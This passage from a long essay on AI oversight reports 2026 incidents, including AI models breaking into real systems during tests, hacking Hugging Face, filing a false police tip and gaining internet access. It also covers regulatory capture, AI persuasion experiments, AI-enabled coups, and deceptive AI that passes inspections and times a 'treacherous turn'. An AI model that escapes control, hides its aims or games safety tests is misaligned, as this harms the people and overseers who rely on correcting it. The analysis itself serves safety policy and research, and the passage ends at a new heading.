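On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend the law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to apply to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. The extension would cover the Hugging Face hack, but probably not a model that hid from its developer without breaking into anything.

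California moved fairly fast once the incidents were public. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated September 18, cited AI agents that had worked to defeat security protocols. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order told agencies to draft new rules, including one for a "kill switch" to shut a model down. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill with that requirement.

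About eight weeks had passed since the hack, which is quick for a government, but agencies still had to write the rules. Two months later, the governor's office announced the "next steps" on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review would not have caught the problem because it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the one that failed in July.

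### Eight cases from 2026

The Hugging Face hack is one of several cases with a fairly clear timeline.

| Case | Event | Detection | Disclosure | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude sends police a false tip | July 18 | By October 7 | To police October 7, to the public October 9 | Anthropic suspends live internet access for internal evaluations |
| Claude models break into real systems during tests | Before the disclosures | By July 30 for the first | July 30 to September 9 | Anthropic publishes an assessment in September |
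| OpenAI models hack Hugging Face | July | Within weeks | Within weeks | State order on September 18 |
| OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | By September 20 | By September 20 | Company account in November | Pause from September 20 to October 1 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | No single event | – | – | First deadline moves from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| UN Secretary-General's call | No single event | – | – | Call on November 23 for a global framework within a year |
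| Lattice-cryptography results | By November 30 | By November 30 | Full papers on November 30 | Outside panel's assessment in November, NIST's by December 3 |
| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use | By December 2 | By December 2 | US government first, public on December 5 without the methods | US agency urges faster switch on December 2 |

The false tip shows how long a mistake can go unnoticed even when nobody is hiding it. Anderson (2026), in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there and indicated that it might have information about a killing.

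Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, and the police called the delay unacceptable. They had held the evidence since July, but the tip had been marked as spam, and they had no indication that it came from an AI. A citizen or an official may receive the first sign of a problem and be unable to recognise it. Brin's proposal to give every AI agent a registered identity might have helped here, if the agent had been required to show its identity when it filled in the form.

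The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had a more basic cause, a misconfiguration that connected the models to the internet. The company had told them they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. An outside inspector could find this kind of misconfiguration before a test begins, but none of the three laws requires such an inspection.

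OpenAI's pause shows how quickly people can act when they have the authority. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

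The 35 seconds cover only the last of the four steps of oversight. If a company took 81 days to notice a problem, as Anthropic may have done with the false tip, cutting the halt time to one second would not help. OpenAI's halt system would help most if an automatic monitor could trigger it. Because the system belongs to OpenAI, a regulator who wanted to use it would first have to persuade or compel the company.

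The slowest cases are political. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. The delay is evidence of how slowly governments can act, but it does not cover the separate rules on the most advanced general-purpose models, which the EU has started to enforce.

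On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That is a very short deadline by diplomatic standards, but at TasteVal's recent pace, research efficiency would double four times before countries had agreed on a text, which they would then have to put into practice.

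### A quick success

Outside experts assessed one important result within days. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography. It hides a secret in a puzzle about a grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, which cryptographers hope even quantum computers cannot solve. Governments are adopting this kind of encryption because a large quantum computer could break much of what is used today.

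The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain puzzles of this kind in quasi-polynomial time. This means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the puzzle's size, n, but much more slowly than an exponential. A simple example is n^(log₂ n). If n is 1,024, then:

quasi-polynomial: 1,024^10 = 2^100 steps

exponential: 2^1,024 steps

Even 2^100 steps is far beyond any present computer, but the difference between the two is enormous, so cryptographers had to find out whether the attack worked against the systems people use. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found, in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), that the attack does not break the two US standards based on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue adopting the standards. Its assessment also dates from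 November, so the members had probably seen the papers in advance. On December 3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

This was easy partly because a computer could check the proofs, so the reviewers did not have to take Anthropic's word or the model's. The question was also precise, and plenty of cryptographers outside the company could answer it. Someone deciding whether an internal model was likely to escape would have few of these advantages. No computer can check a proof that a model will behave well, and many of the people who know the model best work for its developer.

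The answer was also convenient because NIST did not need new standards. If the attack had broken the existing ones, NIST might have realised this just as quickly, but it would then have had to replace them. It began its search for quantum-resistant standards in 2016 and published the first ones in 2024.

### When openness does harm

Five days after the lattice papers, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards were not affected.

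Brin would usually advise publishing the method, but in this case that would have given attackers instructions. An attacker might need days to write a program from a published method, whereas banks, phone makers and governments need months or years to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem before almost everybody else, don't expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027.

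Secrecy helps defenders only if they finish before somebody else makes the same discovery:

time to replace the encryption < time until an attacker finds the weakness

Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third group with a strong enough model might find them too, and there may be little time before that happens. The companies are probably right to withhold the methods for now, but the delay is useful only if people use it to replace the vulnerable systems. On December 2 the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up this replacement immediately.

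Although the methods were withheld from the public, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This shows that a small group with the right expertise can verify a dangerous result without releasing it to everyone. The approach is closer to that of Hughes, who wanted authorities to review some research before publication, than to Brin's. But it requires the public to trust both the companies and the agencies, and an agency that spies on foreign communications may have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret.

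In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because each has different effects. He thought that openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in the short and long run. Sharing code and scientific results would mostly benefit society in the short run, since more people could use them. In the long run, it might make the race to advanced AI closer, and a company in a close race risks falling behind if it slows down for safety.

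If the leading company is six months ahead, it can spend three months on extra safety work and still finish first. If publishing its methods cuts that lead to one month, the same work puts it two months behind. It may then skip the work, or leave the final stage to a less careful competitor.

Brin's safeguard needs rivals of similar strength, but Bostrom argues that a close race gives each of them a reason to hurry. Bostrom also thought that openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI to itself, which favors Brin. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether anyone can make the leaders slow down together. If a regulator can require all of them to do three months of safety work, a close race does much less damage, and the rivals can keep watching one another.

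Bostrom's categories also suggest what disclosure laws should require. Incident reports, safety frameworks and test results mostly concern safety, and companies can publish them without explaining how to build a stronger model. Test results are a partial exception, because competitors who read that a model can do something remarkable learn that the goal is within reach. Publishing the details of a successful attack is more dangerous still. The public needed to hear promptly about the Philadelphia and Hugging Face incidents, and publicizing them gave attackers little they could use.

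### Where the time went

The delays in these cases had different causes, so they need different remedies. In the case of the false tip, most of the delay probably came before anyone noticed, and the months-long breakout before the Hugging Face hack suggests the same problem. Better records of what models do, and people or programs to check those records, would have helped more than a faster legislature.

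Most of California's delay was in deciding what to do. Legislators set the reporting threshold in 2025, before they had seen an incident of this kind, and they set it too high. The state then had to start writing rules. OpenAI, whose executives could order a pause without anyone's consent, decided much faster.

Politics explains the EU's postponement and the slow progress toward a UN framework. Governments already knew about the risks, but they had to reach agreement among many parties with different interests, and neither better monitoring nor a halt button makes that much easier. With the cryptographic weaknesses, noticing the problem and deciding what to do appear to have gone well, and most of the remaining time will go to replacing old systems.

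These incidents are weak evidence about whether people would cope with a hard takeoff. None of the models is known to have improved itself while people were responding, so the time available did not shrink as it would in a hard takeoff. The 81-day delay before Anthropic told the police also caused very little harm. If lives had depended on it, people might have moved much faster, or they might have panicked and chosen badly.

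The models also made little effort to hide. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins it assessed. A system that tried to avoid detection would presumably be harder to catch. The table omits incidents that nobody caught and any that companies discovered but did not disclose. Anthropic appears in it more often than any other company, but this may be because it publishes more, and companies that disclose less look better in a count of known incidents.

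The incidents also do little to show whether a hard takeoff is likely in the first place. Bayes's rule gives the effect of new evidence on a forecast:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if takeoff will be hard ÷ chance if it will be soft)

Misconfigured tests, slow reports and postponed laws are about equally likely with or without a hard takeoff, so the ratio of the two likelihoods is close to 1. Someone who gave a hard takeoff a 20 percent chance before July 2026 should still give it about 20 percent on this evidence. Measurements of how fast AI research is accelerating are much more useful for that forecast.

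The record is better evidence about the overseers. A leading company took 81 days to report a mistake its model had made openly, and a new disclosure law missed the first incident of the kind its drafters feared. Both failures happened under easy conditions, with systems that did little to deceive anyone.

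## Whether overseers would stay independent

Faster incident reports would do little good if the officials who received them had come to serve the companies they oversee. Developers could capture officials and legislators with money, jobs and expertise, as other industries have a long record of doing. The AI itself could also gain influence, because officials and voters depend on its advice or find it persuasive, but there is very little record of this happening.

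### Stigler's market for regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He saw this as a trade in which politicians get votes, donations and jobs for their supporters in return for favours to industry. A government can hand out money, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products and fix prices. One of his examples was the board that regulated American airlines, which had not let a new major airline start since 1938.

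The industry usually outspends the public in fights over regulation because each company has more at stake than each citizen. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and benefit 300 million people by $10 each. The public would gain $3 billion, three times what the companies would lose. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon studying it for a $10 benefit.

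Jobs can have the same effect as donations. In 2010 the US Interior Department's inspector general reported that an official had inspected a company's offshore oil platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. Relying on the industry's expertise can influence even officials who want nothing from it. If only developers understand their models, an agency has to hire from them or ask them for explanations, and it may come to see the risks as they do.

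Stigler's theory is too pessimistic to hold as a general rule. In 1978 Congress voted to end the airline controls he had complained about, although most of the large airlines wanted to keep them. Economists inside and outside the government had argued for years that the controls kept fares high.

Hughes's 2007 chapter describes a case that fits the theory well, in which Congress gave the nuclear industry half a billion dollars of public accident insurance in the 1950s without making sure that the industry could store its waste safely. Hughes relies on public pressure to keep agencies honest, but concedes that citizen groups and diligent regulators are often at a disadvantage against corporate power. Stigler's reasoning suggests that this pressure will be hard to keep up, because companies pay lobbyists to work on a rule for years, while the public tends to care most just after a scandal.

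### Campaign money in 2026

The 2026 congressional elections were a test of how much the AI industry could achieve with money. The industry spent mainly through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that these groups spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

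Most of the money came through two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has considerable support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

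The model for such groups was a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish its opponents and reward its allies in both parties. A group like this may not need to defeat many candidates, because other politicians will notice the few it does defeat.

Its counterpart in AI, Leading the Future, campaigned against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In the Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was still 42 percent of what the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not clearly gain an ally from his defeat.

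The industry did worse in November. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

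These results support Hughes, since an angry public defeated a well-funded industry, but they are weaker evidence than they look. In the closest races, most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had backed them, so their party probably mattered more than the AI money. Leading the Future also put most of its roughly $10 million for the general election into safe seats, where it could hardly change who won. The money might still make the winners more willing to listen later, and much of the trade Stigler described takes place after elections, in the details of bills that few voters read.

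### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a federal court's permission.

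Independent evaluators would examine the companies' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

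This objection is a strong one. Having many independent critics makes it likelier that one of them will spot a flaw, but the same arithmetic can help a company that chooses its own critic. If each of ten evaluators has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, the chance that at least one approves it is about 89 percent:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A company that could try all ten evaluators and show regulators only the favourable report would probably get its approval. The 72-hour rule would make this harder only if an evaluator thought the danger was imminent.

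Critics also thought the draft made it too hard to stop a model. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, and it would have to consider the harm a block would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The department could not set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules later. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

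Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill. He promised to revise the section on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also agreed it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. But he defended the court's role because the power to halt a model is substantial and a government might abuse it.

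Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answers that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards. He also notes that an evaluator the company chose would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

An official who could block any model at will could use that power to punish a company for political reasons. But requiring a court to hear the whole case first would slow oversight further. A block that expired after two weeks unless a court extended it would address much of both concerns.

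The draft shows how expertise becomes influence, because legislators who wanted to know how to regulate AI companies got a text from one of them. It does not show that Anthropic had captured anyone, since Congress had not adopted it. Publicity led Anthropic to promise changes within days of the leak, but the public can't count on somebody leaking every draft.

### Keeping companies at a distance

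Rival advice is the easiest remedy to arrange. LawAI and Encode could tell legislators what Anthropic's wording would mean in court, and legislators could compare that wording with the FRONTIER Act. Competing companies can also expose one another's self-interest, as Brin would expect, but they are less useful when a rule would cost them all money. Even the campaign for stricter rules in 2026 relied heavily on an AI company, so legislators also need advice from unions, universities and civic groups.

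Independent funding has good experimental support from another field. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

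An AI regulator could copy this by charging every large developer a fee and choosing the evaluators itself. AI evaluators would still depend more on the developer than pollution auditors do on the companies they audit, because they need the developer's permission, and often its staff, to test an internal model. The regulator would also need its own experts to tell good evaluations from poor ones.

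Open records let outsiders see who is paying. Journalists could trace most of the campaign money in 2026 because super PACs must report their donors and spending, but there are ways around these rules. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the network had moved more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules. If any bill text that a company gives to a legislator had to be published, the October leak would have been unnecessary.

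### Dependence without a plot

People could also lose influence over their governments even if no company breaks a rule and every AI does what its users ask. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need their work, taxes and cooperation. AI could weaken both incentives.

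Suppose officials at a ministry start asking an AI to summarise long documents. It does this well, so ministers begin to ask it which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws mean. The laws become more complicated, since the AI has no trouble following them. Eventually the people who review the ministry's decisions also need an AI to understand them. A minister who refuses to use it works more slowly than colleagues and rivals. Ministers still sign the laws and citizens still vote, but neither group can easily judge whether the advice was good.

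A change in where governments get their revenue could have a similar effect. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending. A general strike that cuts those taxes by a quarter would cost it 20 percent of its revenue, and it would probably have to negotiate. If taxes on AI companies later replaced most of this revenue, and people provided only 10 percent, the same strike would cost the government 2.5 percent.

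Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries whose governments live on oil revenue and so can ignore their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, with large oil revenues and a healthy democracy. It offers only limited comfort, though, because it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its people to work.

Dependence on AI can also make the first kind of capture worse. As AI companies grow richer, they can spend more on lobbying for rules that make them richer still. Correcting one imbalance may create another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people gain money but come to depend on a government that no longer relies on them.

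*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and does not measure how far the process has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that both assume AI progress will continue without interruption. A long pause would give people time to adapt. The assumption matters more for the loss of jobs and tax revenue than for officials' dependence on AI advice, because officials can already ask an AI to draft a law.

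In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies that include human control of critical decisions, AI advice that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent citizens' interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more benefits a country gives up by restricting AI, the more reason its companies have to evade the restrictions, and the further it may fall behind countries without them.

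### Coups that need fewer people

A small group might use AI to take control much faster. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that coups have always required many people to cooperate. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that all of them go along with it is less than 1 percent:

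0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

If copies of a single AI do the officers' jobs, they are likely to all make the same choice. With the same 5 percent chance of refusal, the plot has a 95 percent chance of getting past them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty before the government installs them, and those models could pass it on to the later models they help build. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else.

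Secret loyalty would be an unusual form of capture, because an agency's officials could all be honest, refuse every bribe, and still follow advice that served somebody else.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup no matter who gives the order, auditing them for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the most powerful ones. Sharing access would create the kind of rivals Brin wants. The danger depends on AI replacing most of the people a coup now needs, so governments still have time to decide which military and police jobs people must keep doing.

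### How well chatbots persuade

An AI might still persuade officials who do not depend on it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has helped run some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

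The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised agreement by 11.8 points relative to the control group. Many people may have become only a little more or less sure of their views, so this figure is not the percentage who changed sides. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained, so a shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four.

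Facts persuaded people better than stories or moral appeals. Models told to offer facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Information about the participant helped by less than one point. The persuasive models were also less accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims, because telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

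A small model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o when its replies were chosen by a second model trained to predict which ones would change people's minds. Citizen groups could therefore afford persuasive AI too, but so could almost anyone who wanted to mislead the public.

The effect on real politics may be much smaller. The participants were paid volunteers, and nobody knows how many people would choose to discuss policy with a chatbot for nine minutes. The participants also heard only one side, whereas voters and regulators usually hear several.

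*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could out-persuade 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, and each was paid for about eight hours of research. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. After most of the debaters returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

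The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Knowing the subject protected people only modestly. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew an issue fairly well and 7.0 among those who knew less. But none of these experiments tested regulators who had weeks to examine a company's evidence and could discuss it with colleagues. The experiments are stronger evidence that AI could sway the voters whose pressure Hughes relies on than that it could persuade an inspector to approve a dangerous model.

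### When every adviser uses the same AI

An agency could also protect its officials from depending on a single AI or giving in to its arguments by consulting another AI that argues the other side, funding independent experts who work without AI, and publishing the advice it receives. These remedies become weaker if every adviser uses the same system.

Suppose an agency asks five consultants whether a model is safe. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and before they start, a safe model and an unsafe one seem equally likely. All five say it is safe. The odds that they are right are:

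Five independent answers: 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1

One AI's answer, repeated five times: 4 to 1

If rival advisers all rely on the same AI, their advice loses most of its value, and the agency may not notice because it still receives a separate report from each. A union and a company might ask the AI different questions, since they want different things. But if the AI is wrong about a danger, all the advisers could make the same mistake.

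Independent funding stops a company from buying a favourable report, but it does not change the advice that overseers get from an AI. It helps more when it pays for people who can do the work without AI. An agency could have its staff decide one case in ten before they see the AI's advice. If the AI gave bad advice in 30 percent of cases and the staff could recognise it, ten checks would have a 97 percent chance of catching bad advice at least once. The method would fail on questions that no person could answer without AI.

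Open records remain useful when people can compare them with something outside the AI. A journalist can check a donation against a bank record, and voters can visit the site of a data centre. A record of what the AI advised is less useful if the only practical way to evaluate it is to ask the same AI.

An agency could also take away the AI's advantage in speed and volume by accepting only short submissions and giving its staff several days to check every claim before they decide. This would make officials harder to overwhelm but also lengthen the oversight delay. In a fast takeoff, officials might have to choose between making up their own minds and acting in time.

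## Whether inspection would reveal a deceptive system

Officials who judge an AI for themselves still need evidence, and much of it comes from tests of how the AI behaves. A system with aims its makers did not intend has reason to behave well while it is weak or being watched, so good behavior under inspection is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### From smiling faces to the treacherous turn

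In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky described a version of the problem that involves no deception. He retold a story that he said might not be true. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It correctly sorted all the photographs the researchers had set aside for testing, but when the Pentagon tried it on new ones, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The test photographs had the same flaw as the training photographs, so the test could not reveal the mistake.

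An AI's goals could be wrong in a way that doesn't show while it is weak. Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes an example from Yudkowsky's dispute with Hibbard, in which a network that has learned to recognise smiling people might also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. An AI with the goal of producing smiles has to please people while it is weak, but if it became far more powerful it might cover the planet with tiny pictures instead. Until it has that option it has nothing to hide, so even a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong.

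Loosemore doubts that a machine capable of such an absurd choice deserves to be called superintelligent. But a machine could know exactly what people meant and still not care. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that people often understand one another's values but disagree with them.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named the deliberate kind of deception the "treacherous turn". An AI cooperates while it is weak, increasingly so as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough. Goertzel (2015), in an essay also called *Superintelligence*, argues that nearly all of the book's main ideas had already appeared in Yudkowsky's writing, though Bostrom set them out more rigorously.

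*Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (Danaher, 2014) explains how Bostrom answers an obvious criticism of his case for doom, which is that developers could confine each new system, watch it, and release only those that behave well. Bostrom replies that a dangerous system might pass this test. He also expects people to have grown overconfident by then, because for years the smarter machines will have been the safer ones. Better self-driving cars, for example, have fewer crashes. The pattern reverses when a machine becomes smart enough to plan around the people who test it.

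*Treacherous Turn*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons why a deceptive system would seem friendly at first. It may gain more by trading with people than it could take by force, and people could still shut it down or change its goals if it alarmed them. Both reasons disappear as it grows stronger.

Whether waiting pays depends partly on how long the system can expect to remain in use. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of getting its way if it acts now, and would have an 80 percent chance in a year. If it also has an 80 percent chance of lasting the year, waiting gives it:

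0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

If developers replace their models so often that a deceptive system has only a 5 percent chance of lasting until it is harder to stop, waiting gives it a 4 percent chance of success. It would then do slightly better to act at once, when people are likely to notice and stop it, so rapid replacement might help overseers. But Bostrom points out that replacement might not matter to a system that expected its developers to give the next one a similar goal.

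Training may not remove the problem either. People back up moral lessons with rewards and punishments, and Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that these might fail with an AGI that had become vastly more powerful than its teachers. They cite research suggesting that therapy can make psychopathic criminals more dangerous by improving the social skills they use to manipulate people, though they also cite a more optimistic researcher. Similarly, if developers penalise bad behaviour whenever a test reveals it, a system might learn to behave well, or it might only learn what testers dislike.

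### What a passed test shows

A pass is useful evidence to the extent that safe systems pass more often than unsafe ones. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 are unsafe, so the chance that any one of them is unsafe starts at 20 percent. Safe systems pass a certain test 95 percent of the time and unsafe ones 30 percent of the time. This means that 760 safe systems and 60 unsafe ones pass. The chance that a system is unsafe, given that it has passed, is:

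60 ÷ (60 + 760) ≈ 7%

If the unsafe systems recognise the test and pass 90 percent of the time, the chance is:

180 ÷ (180 + 760) ≈ 19%

In the second case the inspector has learned almost nothing. A regulator willing to accept a 10 percent risk should approve the system in the first case and refuse it in the second, even though the test report would look the same in both. If only half of the unsafe systems recognise the test, the risk is about 14 percent, and the regulator should still refuse.

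A failed test is evidence that a system is unsafe, even if unsafe systems can recognise the test. If they don't recognise it, 140 of them fail along with 40 safe systems, so 78 percent of the systems that fail are unsafe. If they do recognise it, only 20 of them fail along with the same 40 safe systems, and the share drops to 33 percent. That is still well above the original 20 percent, so an inspector who distrusts passes should take failures seriously.

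Repeating the test helps much less when systems can recognise it. If the results were independent and unsafe systems passed each test 30 percent of the time, a system that passed five in a row would have a less than 0.1 percent chance of being unsafe. If unsafe systems passed each test 90 percent of the time, that chance would be 16 percent. About 23 percent of safe systems would also fail at least one of the five tests. The results probably wouldn't be independent anyway, since a system that recognises one test is likely to recognise similar ones.

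Nobody knows how often unsafe systems pass inspection. To measure this, researchers would need systems they already knew were unsafe, including some that hid this well. They can build unsafe systems on purpose, but these may not resemble one that turned out unsafe by accident.

### Whether good behaviour can ever count

Taken to the extreme, the argument would mean that nothing a system did could count in its favour. Danaher compares this with sceptical theism, a reply to the claim that pointless suffering is evidence against God. Sceptical theists answer that God's mind is so far beyond ours that we can't tell whether the suffering is pointless. Critics think this reply would also undermine the inferences from experience that people make all the time. Danaher suggests that the comparison could either discredit the case for doom or give people another reason to accept it. The second makes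 sense if people shouldn't build machines they can never check.

In this calculation, a pass would be completely uninformative only if unsafe systems passed 95 percent of the time, as often as safe ones. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to expect a very capable deceiver to pass often, but it doesn't establish that every unsafe system will be such a deceiver.

Goertzel agrees that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn, but he sees no reason to think it especially likely. He objects that Bostrom repeatedly treats what is possible as if it were probable. He argues that people will design and teach AIs, so the AIs' goals won't be a random selection from all possible goals. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, Goertzel proposes that an AGI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it through interaction and experience as it approaches human level. This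 is a hypothesis, and the tank story shows that people can be wrong about what a system has learned from them.

His suggestion to look for treacherous turns in AIs that are still weaker than people is more useful to an inspector. Researchers could learn which conditions produce them and whether an AI's relationship with its makers matters. An AI might also reveal its unwanted aims before it became good at hiding them, which later writers called a "sordid stumble".

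Inspectors would catch a system's clumsy early attempts at deception only if that stage lasted long enough. If they visit every 13 weeks and the stage lasts six months, they will have about two chances to see it. If it lasts two weeks, the chance that a visit falls within it is 2 ÷ 13, or about 15 percent. Faster progress would therefore make deception harder to catch, and would also leave less time to respond.

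### Models that suspect a test

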